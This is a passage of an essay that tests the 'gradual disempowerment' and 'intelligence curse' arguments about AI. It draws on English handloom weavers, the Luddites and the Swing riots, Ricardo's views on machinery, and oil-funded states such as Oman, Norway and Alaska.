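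People can lose influence through a series of small steps, even if they could have reversed each one when they took it. Firms stop training people for jobs they expect to automate, so the alternative to AI disappears before anyone has decided to give it up. Countries that turn back alone fall behind those that don't. The claim that this loss could become irreversible is the hardest part of *Gradual Disempowerment* to assess, because every past regime that seemed permanent depended on people and eventually fell, and no one has observed a regime that doesn't depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the point of no return might lie. They propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and how far elections still change what governments do.

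## Handloom weavers and machine breakers in England, 1800–1850

Around 1800, a man who wove cotton on a handloom in the north of England earned two or three times as much as a laborer, but by the middle of the century a building laborer earned three or four times as much as a weaver, according to Robert Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016). This happened to roughly a quarter of a million people when machines took over their trade. Most of them had no vote, since fewer than one in ten British men did before 1832, and unions were illegal until 1824. Their history is a partial test of the claim that people lose influence once nobody needs their work. On the whole, the weavers asked Parliament to set a legal minimum for the piece rates that merchants paid them, rather than to ban the machines.

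### How many weavers there were and what they earned

The statistician George Henry Wood published most of the figures in 1910. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reprints his series and adds counts of power looms from other sources. Pay is in old pence (240 to the pound), and a dash means the sources give no figure.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Power looms | Weaver's weekly pay | Factory worker's weekly pay |
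|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | – | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | few | 240 | 121 |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 107,000 | 2,400 | – | – |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 14,150 | 99 | 124 |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 187,000 | – | 75 | – |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 208,000 | at least 100,000 | – | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | – | – | – |

The head counts are rough. An 1835 history of the trade gives 250,000 weavers in 1834, while Wood's series gives about 200,000 and falling. Pay varied widely around the reported figures because weavers earned by the piece and some worked much faster than others. The figures also understate the decline, since weavers worked longer as rates fell. They reportedly worked four days a week in the good years before 1800, and six days of 14 to 16 hours by the 1830s. But much of the evidence comes from inquiries that weavers had petitioned for, so they had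 reason to exaggerate. Acemoglu and Johnson trust the overall picture because witnesses with no sympathy for the weavers described the same collapse. A parliamentary committee in 1835 measured the collapse by how much food a weaver's income could buy. Around 1800, a week's income could buy 100 pounds of flour or 55 pounds of meat. By the early 1820s, it could buy 63 percent less food, averaged over four staples.

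The power loom can't explain all of the fall in pay, because much of it came before there were many power looms. Weekly pay had dropped by 59 percent by 1820, when Britain had about 14,000 power looms. Each was about as fast as a good hand weaver but ran for longer hours, so together they did the work of perhaps 25,000 people, or a tenth of the trade. Weaving was easy to learn and a hand loom was cheap, and the number of weavers grew by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820, partly because soldiers came home from the Napoleonic Wars. The weavers were underbidding one another well before the machine could replace most of them. After 1820 the power loom kept their pay from recovering.

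Some historians think weavers stayed in the trade out of pride, because factory work meant giving up control of their own day. That was probably part of the reason, but there were also few jobs to move to. Factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and owners preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to discipline.

### Why a slow machine could undercut them

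At first, the power loom was slower than the hand weavers it displaced. By Allen's count, a good hand weaver averaged 65 passes of the shuttle a minute, allowing for time spent setting up and mending threads. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks of Stockport patented in 1803, averaged 35. But a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, while a weaver at home worked about nine and a half. The women who tended it also earned less than hand weavers. Another Stockport inventor, Thomas Johnson, built a machine that stiffened the yarn with flour paste before it went on the loom, which allowed one worker with an assistant to run two looms.

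The weavers' high pay also helped bring the power loom into use. Spinning machines had made yarn very cheap in the 1780s, so merchants needed far more people to weave it, and pay soared. Allen calculates that at the prices of 1800 to 1814, a power loom making 38 passes a minute with Johnson's machine would have returned 15 percent a year, enough to attract investors. If weavers had earned only a laborer's wage, cloth would have been about a tenth cheaper, and a loom would have needed 64 passes a minute just to break even, a speed looms did not reach until around 1820. Allen concludes that without those years of high pay, the power loom might never have been invented. His calculations are better evidence for a delay than for that conclusion, since other inventors were already working on the problem in the 1790s.

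Ulster's linen weavers kept their work decades longer because their wages were low. The cotton power loom could weave linen with small changes, but manufacturers had little reason to install it while a man would work a handloom for a shilling a day. They began installing it in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had reduced the workforce and wages had risen. In Restrepo's terms, the Ulster weavers had been working below the ceiling that the machine set on their pay. That ceiling kept falling as power looms got faster, reaching 100 passes a minute by 1836 and 200 by 1860.

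### Petitions, strikes and broken looms

The weavers began by petitioning for a minimum wage, and in 1807 more than 100,000 of them reportedly signed. In May 1808 the government minister George Rose brought a minimum wage bill before the House of Commons, but so many members spoke against it that he withdrew it. Thousands of weavers protested in Manchester, where soldiers broke up the crowd and killed a man. The strike that followed won promises of higher rates, which did not last. In 1813 Parliament repealed an Elizabethan law that had allowed magistrates to set wages.

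A minimum wage might also have backfired. By Allen's numbers, even a bad power loom was worth buying when hand weaving was expensive, so a legal minimum in 1808 could have brought the factories sooner. But it would have stopped the weavers from underbidding one another, which was the more urgent problem at that date, and those who kept their work would have had some better years. To protect them for long, the bill would have had to cover cloth from power looms too. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, quotes a weaver who seems to have seen this. He wanted power looms to be charged as much as hand weavers paid, apparently in taxes, so that weavers would "have some chance of competing". Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax on automated jobs is a similar modern idea.

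Large-scale machine breaking began in Nottinghamshire in 1811. The machine breakers called themselves followers of Ned Ludd, an invented leader, and most were not cotton weavers. In Nottinghamshire they were stocking knitters, whose frames were an old technology. They broke the frames of employers who cut pay or made shoddy goods. In Yorkshire they were croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woolen cloth and whose work a new machine could do. Luddites attacked power looms only in Lancashire and Cheshire, and in April 1812 they burned down a weaving mill at Westhoughton.

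The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. In 1812 Parliament made destroying stocking frames and similar machines punishable by death. The poet Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. Three had murdered the mill owner William Horsfall, and the others had attacked a mill or robbed houses, often for weapons. Some Nottinghamshire employers had raised pay for a while, but the Yorkshire croppers lost their trade within a few years.

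Handloom weavers made their largest attack in April 1826, during a slump, when crowds in Lancashire destroyed more than 1,000 power looms in a few days. Soldiers shot and killed several people. Britain had tens of thousands of power looms by then, so the crowds had destroyed a few percent at most, and owners could buy replacements.

Local resistance to machinery gave workers little protection, even when it succeeded. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, silk weavers in London's Spitalfields district and the eastern counties were so hostile to machinery that apparently nobody tried to introduce it there. Manufacturers in Manchester and Macclesfield then undersold them completely. A ban on automation that covers only some firms has the same weakness.

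When petitions failed, many weavers began to demand the vote. In August 1819, perhaps 60,000 people met in Manchester to call for parliamentary reform. Cavalry charged the crowd and killed more than a dozen people in what soon became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Acemoglu and Johnson directly link the weavers' anger over wages to this demand for representation.

In the 1830s the weavers gained an unusually strong ally in John Fielden, MP for Oldham, who was one of the country's largest cotton manufacturers and used power looms himself. He backed bills to have local boards set minimum piece rates, but the Commons rejected them. A royal commission reported in 1841 that the government could do very little, and advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

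Fielden had more success on behalf of factory workers. In 1847 he got Parliament to pass the Ten Hours Act, which limited the working day of women and teenagers in textile mills. These workers had no more votes than the weavers, but the mills couldn't run without them. The comparison is imperfect because the factory movement also had the support of landowners who resented the manufacturers, and a limit on hours may have frightened MPs less than a minimum wage. Still, Fielden, a determined MP with wealth and expert knowledge, could not get the weavers a minimum rate for work the economy could do without.

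### The threshing machine and the vote

Farm laborers used violence on a larger scale in 1830. Many earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, which meant beating grain from its husks. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. From August, laborers across England burned barns and haystacks, demanded money and smashed threshing machines, often after sending letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing".

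*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tests whether threshing machines caused the riots. It matches newspaper advertisements and farming surveys that mentioned the machines with riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6 percent of parishes without a recorded machine and in 26.1 percent of those with one. That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so the paper also uses differences in soil. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the mood of the laborers. Those parishes also had fewer riots in 1830, although they had been no calmer before. From these soil differences, the paper estimates that each additional machine caused about six and a half riots.

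That number is too high to take literally. The simple comparison, with controls, gives fewer than 0.4 riots per machine, and the advertisements missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements. If the records were equally incomplete elsewhere, there were about nine machines for every one recorded, and the estimate falls to about 0.7 riots per machine. An effect that large still makes it hard to deny that the machines were an important cause.

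Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, presumably because laborers who could find other work left instead of rioting. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, where poor families used to keep a cow or some sheep. Both results, which the researchers treat as suggestive, fit the idea that people fight hardest over a job when they have no other way to make a living.

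The state put down the rising with troops. Courts passed 252 death sentences, and the authorities carried out 19 of them. But the laborers may have achieved more than the Luddites. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas with riots. This result is weaker evidence than the rest because the published article leaves it out.

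The riots may also have changed who could vote. In 1831 the Whig government under Earl Grey was trying to give the vote to more property owners and seats to the growing industrial cities. On 22 March its bill passed a vote in the Commons by 302 to 301, so a single supporter could have defeated it by switching sides. Grey knew that a majority of one would not get the bill through the House of Lords, and the king dissolved Parliament at his request. The election that followed was in effect a referendum on reform, and the Whigs won it comfortably.

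Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether the riots contributed to that victory. They counted how many of 2,818 riots happened within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies, then compared the Whigs' share of seats with their share in earlier elections. Places with more riots nearby swung further toward the Whigs. By the simplest estimate, the riots explain about half of the party's gain between 1830 and 1831. Because the unrest had spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, they also used travel time from Sevenoaks to isolate the part of the rioting that was unrelated to local politics. That method, and another that matched similar constituencies, gave effects two to five times as large, enough to account for the whole gain. The riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which was held before most of them happened,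 so it is less likely that they broke out in places already leaning toward reform.

However, Sevenoaks is close to London, so a town's travel time from it may also reflect how much contact the town had with politics in the capital. The election was also just one of several points at which the bill could have failed. The Lords rejected it that autumn, and it passed in June 1832 only after unrest in the cities, some of it organized by middle-class reformers, and a promise from the king to create new peers if necessary. *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, Aidt and Franck's earlier study of the reform, found that it also had some popular support. The riots probably made a real difference to the election, but it is impossible to know whether the Act would have failed without them.

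The laborers got nothing from the Act. It raised the electorate from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent, and the new voters were mostly householders and tenants of some means. There is little evidence that the rioters had wanted parliamentary reform. They frightened existing voters, who then shared power with the class just below their own, partly to keep it from siding with the poor.

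The laborers could frighten voters even if nobody needed their work. There were many of them, haystacks and barns were common and easy to burn whether or not a man had a job, and the government had a limited number of soldiers. People could therefore keep this source of influence after the economy stopped needing them, at least until the state automated its police and army.

### Ricardo changes his mind

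David Ricardo, the most influential economist of the period, first thought that machinery was good for workers. He told the House of Commons in 1819 that it did not reduce the demand for labor. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, saying that his views had changed considerably. In a letter that June he wrote that if machines could do all the work that labor did, nobody would demand labor.

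In his chapter, Ricardo explains the loss with an example. A capitalist spends £13,000 a year on workers, who produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, and he keeps £2,000 as profit. One year he has half of them build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 worth of necessities. After he takes his usual £2,000 from the necessities, only £5,500 is left to pay workers the following year. He has kept his profit and gained a machine, but more than half of the jobs he used to pay for are gone. Ricardo no longer believed that machinery had to benefit workers, though he expected higher profits to lead in time to more saving and new employment. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then move abroad.

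Ricardo's reason for changing his mind is uncertain. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers were a major reason, because he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief from 1819 and must have heard about their condition. They admit that nobody has found a moment or document that proves this. Ricardo had rejected a similar argument that another economist, John Barton, made to him in 1817, which suggests that events persuaded him rather than theory.

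Acemoglu and Johnson use the case to work out when workers benefit from new machines. A machine can raise output per worker while lowering what an employer gains from hiring one more person, and wages depend on that gain. Workers benefit if automation makes an industry grow so much that it needs more people for the remaining tasks, or if new kinds of work appear. Mechanical spinning increased the demand for weavers in the first way in the 1780s. When weaving itself was automated, spinning was already mechanized, and no other industry was growing fast enough to take in 240,000 people. Even favorable technology may not help workers who can't bargain or vote, because employers can keep most of the gain. Acemoglu and Johnson see the same choice in AI. They expect results as bad as the weavers' or worse if companies use it mainly to replace people and monitor those who remain, but think wages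 could rise if companies use it to give workers better information and new tasks.

Their emphasis on political power is harder to establish from this period. Historians broadly agree that real wages in Britain rose steadily from the mid- or late 1830s, some thirty years before the Reform Act of 1867 gave many urban workingmen the vote. Unions had been legal since 1824, though under tight restrictions, so workers had some power. But demand for labor from railways and heavy industry seems to have come before the vote. Historians also dispute how bad the earlier decades were for workers in general. Estimates of the rise in real wages between 1815 and 1851 run from 21 to 51 percent, depending mostly on the price index, but the weavers' losses appear whichever index one uses.

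The comparison with AI is weakest here because employers stopped needing handloom weavers but still needed British workers as a whole. By Wood's figures, the cotton industry employed about 366,000 people in 1820 and 371,000 in 1850, even though power looms had taken over nearly all the weaving. Children who would have become weavers went into the mills, and others went to the railways, mines and engineering works. When workers demanded the vote in the 1860s, they had the support of reform leagues and unions whose members employers could not do without. A weaver in 1830 had lost his leverage, but his grandchildren gained some in industries that needed human labor. In an economy like the one in Restrepo's model, they would have had no such industries to move to.

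## Oil states, where governments do not depend on taxpayers

The handloom weavers lost their leverage in a country that still needed workers, but the governments of some oil-exporting countries have needed very little of their citizens' work for decades. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state funded mainly by income from a resource rather than by taxing its people's work. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, uses these states as a model to predict that governments and companies living on income from AI will stop investing in people. Oil states have not all turned out the same way, however. Norway has saved more than $300,000 per citizen, while most people in Equatorial Guinea live in extreme poverty.

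### Why a ruler pays for schools

Drago and Laine assume that powerful organizations look after people out of self-interest rather than kindness. A state builds schools, roads and courts because productive citizens pay more tax and unhappy ones can vote the government out or revolt. A software company does its engineers' laundry because they might otherwise leave for a competitor. Once AI does the work, this spending no longer brings in money. Even if parents always prefer a human teacher, somebody still needs a reason to fund the school.

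A small model with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a ruler spends *s* thousand dollars a year on each citizen's education and health. The citizen then produces *a* × 20√*s* thousand dollars' worth of output, and the state takes 30 percent of it in tax. The letter *a* stands for how much output depends on people. It is 1 today and would be 0 if their work were worth nothing. A ruler who wants only revenue keeps spending until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar in tax:

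3*a* / √*s* = 1, so *s* = 9*a*²

With *a* at 1, he spends $9,000 per citizen. If he spent only $4,000, another dollar would return $1.50, and if he spent $16,000, another dollar would return 75 cents. When *a* drops by half, he cuts spending by three quarters.

Most rulers also have political reasons to spend. Spending may win votes, satisfy a court or prevent a revolt, and some rulers care about their people. Suppose these reasons are worth half as much to the ruler as the tax that spending brings in today, and that their value stays the same as *a* falls. He then spends (3*a* + 1.5)².

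| How much output depends on people (*a*) | Spending per citizen, revenue only | Spending per citizen, with political reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,000 | $20,250 |
| 0.5 | $2,250 | $9,000 |
| 0.1 | $90 | $3,240 |
| 0 | $0 | $2,250 |

In the bottom row, the ruler still spends money on people, but only for political reasons. People who disagree about the intelligence curse mostly disagree about whether the $2,250 would last. Drago and Laine doubt it, because they think economic and military needs shape politics in the long run. One of their examples is bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Inequality fell with the arrival of iron, which was common enough to arm whole armies.

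The model also shows a gap in the comparison with oil. A ruler who finds oil gets rich, but his citizens can still learn trades and pay taxes. If he wanted as much money as possible, he would take the oil income and keep the schools open. So oil can explain neglect only if the ruler is too rich to bother with taxes or fears what educated people would demand. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, mention both the lower relative payoff and the fear. AI could be worse than oil because it might eliminate the return on schooling.

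The state might still collect taxes on wages after AGI, because in Restrepo's model total wages don't fall unless something like land is scarce. But schools pay for themselves through the difference between what trained and untrained people earn. If a machine can replace an accountant as cheaply as a cleaner, that difference disappears even though both still have jobs.

### Does oil keep dictators in power?

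The best-known test of the political claim, Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. States that relied more on oil exports had lower scores five years later, after allowing for income, religion, membership of the OECD club of mostly rich countries and earlier scores. For a state as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports equaled about 45 percent of GDP, the estimated loss was 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops did not lower scores, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and the income goes mainly to private owners. The estimated effect of oil shrank by 40 percent when Ross allowed for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa being less democratic in general.

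Poor countries suffered most. In Ross's model, a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 loses 0.93 points when it discovers a field that yields $10 billion of oil exports a year. With an average income of $8,000, it loses only 0.16 points.

One explanation Ross examined, the closest to the intelligence curse, is that people who pay no taxes don't demand a say in government. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and goods were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the effect of oil by 17 percent. Allowing for military spending, in a smaller sample, reduced it by 6 percent. Both explanations are plausible, but together they leave most of the effect unexplained. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years.

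Ross reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself at other times. This weakens his result because countries differ in lasting ways, such as their colonial history, that might explain both their dictatorships and their failure to develop any industry besides oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pursued this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data from 1800 to 2006 on 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. More resource income went with less democracy in 8 countries and with more democracy in 19, and they found no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

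Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that each side was partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with oil became democracies about as often as those without it. After 1980, countries that produced less than $100 of oil per person a year became democratic at more than twice the rate of those that produced more. With a cutoff of $500, the ratio was five to one. The oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, as Haber and Menaldo observed, but the rest of the world democratized much more. Haber and Menaldo missed this because half of their study did not compare resource-rich countries with any others.

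The change probably happened because governments started to receive the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalized their oil or renegotiated the contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profit rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974. Andersen and Ross admit that they can't prove this was the cause. Their estimate of the damage also depends heavily on the starting year they assume. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if they assume the damage began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if they assume it began in 1984.

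Most later work supports Andersen and Ross. Many poor countries publish incomplete statistics, and when the political scientist Ranjit Lall corrected for the missing data, he found the same harm after nationalization. But O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found that oil had no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled the earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that is too large to ignore but varies a lot between regions. Latin America is the clearest exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning showing that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic than their neighbors.

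Together, these studies suggest that oil has helped existing dictators since about 1980 but has seldom turned a democracy into a dictatorship. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy*, which similarly found that most states became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. For people in democracies, this is the most encouraging part of the comparison with AI. But democracy is different from investment in people, because a ruler who holds no free elections can still build hospitals.

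### Equatorial Guinea and Oman

Equatorial Guinea and Oman each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. According to Eibl and Hertog's figures in *The Intelligence Curse*, Oman reduced deaths among young children from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea reduced them from 263 to 109, which was still worse than the average for sub-Saharan Africa. The comparison favors Oman because it began exporting oil in 1967, whereas Equatorial Guinea's large fields began producing only in the 1990s. Even so, 15 years of oil income should have been enough for Equatorial Guinea to reduce child deaths further.

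Teodoro Obiang seized power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979 by overthrowing his uncle. A small group around him controls the oil money, and the security services are the only well-developed part of the state. Ordinary people have almost no sources of influence that don't depend on work. Obiang officially wins more than 90 percent of the vote, and the courts don't restrain him. Foreign companies pump the oil from platforms at sea, so a general strike on land would do him little harm. Equatorial Guinea is close to the case in the bottom row of the table, and its government lacks the political reasons to spend.

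Oman's Sultan Qaboos did have a political reason to share oil income. He overthrew his father in 1970, during a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar, and spent heavily on schools, clinics and roads while his army fought the rebels. Eibl and Hertog argue that a credible threat of revolt made several Gulf monarchies share their oil income. Qaboos may have wanted to modernize the country anyway, and nobody can cleanly separate that wish from his fear of revolt. Where institutions are weak, a ruler can change a great deal, but other individuals usually can't.

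Drago and Laine don't think Oman's approach would work with AI. A ruler who shares money out of fear of his people can stop once he no longer fears them, and Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and armed drones to end that fear permanently. Some accounts, however, make the oil states look worse than they are. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among rentier states where most citizens live in "abject poverty", which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

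The richest Gulf states also fit the theory poorly. In Qatar and Kuwait, most citizens with jobs work for the government, and migrants do most of the other work. The economy could manage without many of the citizens, yet they receive free schooling, health care and generous pay. It could not manage without the migrants, who have few rights and can lose their visas if they make trouble. How people are treated there depends more on citizenship than on usefulness. The citizens are still a fair example of relative disempowerment, since they live well but have little control over who rules them.

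### Norway and the geologist who missed no train

Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and an immigrant helped decide how the country would manage it. Farouk al-Kasim, an Iraqi petroleum geologist married to a Norwegian, moved to Norway in 1968 because their youngest son had cerebral palsy and could get better care there. During a wait of several hours for a connecting train in Oslo, he walked to the Ministry of Industry and asked for a list of oil companies working in Norway. The ministry had only a few people dealing with oil, and it soon hired him to interpret the results of test wells in the North Sea. He concluded that a large discovery was likely. At the end of 1969, Phillips Petroleum struck oil at Ekofisk, which turned out to be one of the largest offshore fields in the world.

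Al-Kasim then helped draft a plan for running the industry. In 1972 parliament created a state oil company, Statoil, and a separate Petroleum Directorate to supervise it and the foreign companies, so that the state's oil business would not regulate itself. Parliament added a special tax on oil profits in 1975 and passed a law creating a savings fund in 1990. The government made its first deposit in 1996. Since 2001, governments have followed a guideline to spend only about as much as the fund's expected return, now 3 percent a year. Drago and Laine put the fund's value at over $1.7 trillion.

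Much of this would probably have happened without al-Kasim. Phillips would still have drilled at Ekofisk, and Norway had claimed its seabed in 1963 and begun licensing it in 1965, before he arrived. Norwegian law had also kept hydroelectric power under national control since the early twentieth century, so politicians already knew how to bargain with foreign companies over a natural resource. His most distinctive contribution may have come later, when he managed reserves at the Directorate. He pushed companies to extract more from each field, for example by injecting water at Ekofisk. The operators originally expected to recover about 17 percent of the oil there and now expect about half. If he was responsible for even a few percentage points of that increase, his work earned Norway an enormous sum.

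He had influence only because the ministry needed his work. He knew things that the ministry didn't know and could not quickly learn from anyone else. If officials had had an AI system that could interpret test wells, they would have given him his list of companies and let him leave.

His advice also reached people who could use it, whereas a geologist with the same ideas in Equatorial Guinea would have had nobody to give them to. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service, working courts and an active press.

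Norway is a weaker test of the intelligence curse than its wealth suggests, because it never stopped needing its people. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, by Drago and Laine's figures. In Ross's ranking for 1995, fuel exports equaled 13 percent of Norway's economy and 46 percent of Kuwait's. The Norwegian state still gets most of its revenue from an economy that runs on human work, so it still has an economic reason to pay for schools. Norway's example shows that good institutions can manage a windfall, but it doesn't show whether they would survive if the country had no other source of income.

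### Alaska and the governor who wanted everyone paid

Alaska has gone further than Norway in using oil money instead of taxing its people. It has had no personal income tax since 1980 and no state sales tax. It also pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil savings, largely because of Jay Hammond, a Republican bush pilot and fisherman who became governor in December 1974. He won by 287 votes, so 144 of his voters could have reversed the result by voting for his opponent.

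Alaskans wanted to save because they had already seen the state spend most of a $900 million windfall within a few years. Companies had paid the money in 1969 for drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution by a margin of about two to one. The amendment put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and lease income into a Permanent Fund, whose principal could be used only for investments. Oil began flowing through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline the next year, so Alaska, like Norway, had its main rule in place before most of the money arrived.

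Hammond wanted to pay residents a dividend to give each of them a personal reason to stop politicians from raiding the fund. His original plan paid $50 for each year a person had lived in Alaska since statehood. Two recently arrived lawyers, Ronald and Patricia Zobel, sued, arguing that the plan discriminated against newcomers, and the US Supreme Court agreed with them in June 1982. The legislature had prepared an equal payment in case that happened, and the state sent out its first checks that year, for $1,000 each. The Zobels probably changed how much hundreds of thousands of people received, and they needed only a good legal argument and a court that the state would obey.

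Hammond also opposed abolishing the income tax, but he failed to persuade the legislature. He thought people who paid nothing would stop paying attention to how the state spent its money, the same link between taxation and accountability that Ross tested two decades later.

For more than thirty years, the dividend worked as he had hoped. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and 83 percent said no. But when oil prices collapsed after 2014, the state had a huge deficit and no income tax to raise. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which cut each check from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued.

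The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017. It held that the amendment protects the money in the fund but not the payment of its earnings to residents. Legislators have to approve the dividend every year like any other expense, and a governor can veto it. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to pay the full amount under the old formula, but the legislature has kept paying less. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same dollar amount as the first check, although prices have more than tripled since then.

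Hammond almost certainly changed the outcome more than al-Kasim did. Alaska might well have set up a savings fund under another governor, since New Mexico, Wyoming and Texas all have one, but none of those states sends every resident a check. His power came from votes and the governor's office, neither of which depended on Alaskans being useful to an employer. The dividend later shrank, even though residents kept the right to vote, most of them wanted the money, and they elected a governor who promised it. It had to compete with spending on schools and roads and with opposition to an income tax.

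### Where AI may differ from oil

Even the richest oil state needs some workers and soldiers. The Shah of Iran spent much of his oil income on the military. In the autumn of 1978 his oil workers went on strike, and production fell from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The following February his generals declared the army neutral, and the monarchy collapsed. A few tens of thousands of workers had this much power because the state depended on so few people for nearly all of its income. If AI ran the wells and the army, a ruler in the Shah's position would not face a strike by oil workers or an army that declared itself neutral. Drago and Laine add that oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. AI would not give rulers that reason, because it does not run out.

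Oil states also sell to countries whose people have jobs. If AI replaced most workers everywhere, those customers would disappear, and companies and governments would have to trade mostly with one another, as Drago and Laine expect. Oil states provide no evidence on whether an economy can run that way.

Another difference is that companies currently own AI. Andersen and Ross found no clear sign that oil protected dictators when foreign companies kept most of the profit. Private ownership of AI would also leave governments dependent on taxes, but in an automated economy they might have very few wages to tax, whereas oil states before nationalization could tax farmers and merchants. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational AI companies can also shift their profits to countries with low taxes. A government could therefore need its citizens' money but be unable to raise it, while the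 companies would have little need for the government or its citizens.

If governments manage to tax these companies, they will start to resemble rentier states, and people can measure this change. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when public finances look more like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's.

Competition might keep AI from producing oil-like profits. An oil field is valuable for decades, but an AI model can be obsolete within months, and its maker has to spend heavily on the next one. If rival companies drive prices down close to cost, the gains go to AI's users rather than its owners. Profits could then move to the owners of scarce chips, energy and land, in which case the resource curse would return with different beneficiaries. The outcome depends on how many companies keep competing, and the history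 of oil, where seven companies and then a cartel controlled the market, gives little reason to expect that many will.

### How Drago and Laine would prevent it

Drago and Laine sum up their remedies as "avert", "diffuse" and "democratize". They start with averting disasters because they expect a pandemic or cyberattack made with AI to push governments into taking central control of the technology, the outcome they fear most. To prevent such disasters, they want public money for defenses such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing wastewater for new diseases and using AI to rewrite insecure software.

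Drago and Laine use "diffuse" to mean keeping people productive for as long as possible. They favor tools that help a worker over agents that replace one, along with cheap open models and systems that small businesses can train on their own knowledge. Later, each person would have an AI agent that earns money using its owner's judgment and taste, and the state would tax the owner's income. In the model, this is an attempt to stop *a* from falling. But if the agent does nearly all the work, the state gains by improving the agent and may gain nothing from educating its owner. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

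Drago and Laine offered the first of these ideas as a way to gain time. In 2025 they estimated that AI would need almost seven years to complete month-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability if the length of task it could handle kept doubling about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), put the more recent doubling time at 4.2 months for the same reliability. At that pace, AI would need about four years. Office work with vague goals may take AI longer than software does, as they expect, but the time for building institutions around human work looks shorter than it did when they wrote.

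Their political proposals include campaign finance reform, stronger laws against corruption, and faster courts and legislatures. They also suggest a public wealth fund with stakes in highly automated companies, and a constitutional duty for governments to meet basic needs. They admit that such measures "alone won’t be stable" if the state has no economic reason to keep them. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a sympathetic reply, recommends citizens' assemblies chosen by lot. These have the same weakness, because a government that can ignore voters can also ignore an assembly.

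Alaska's experience suggests that such a guarantee lasts longer in a constitution than in ordinary law. The part of Hammond's scheme that voters put into the constitution has lasted fifty years, while a single veto by a governor could halve the part that rested on ordinary law. A constitutional right to a payment would have been harder to cut, but it would still have depended on the governor obeying the courts. Alaska's history doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs anyone's consent.

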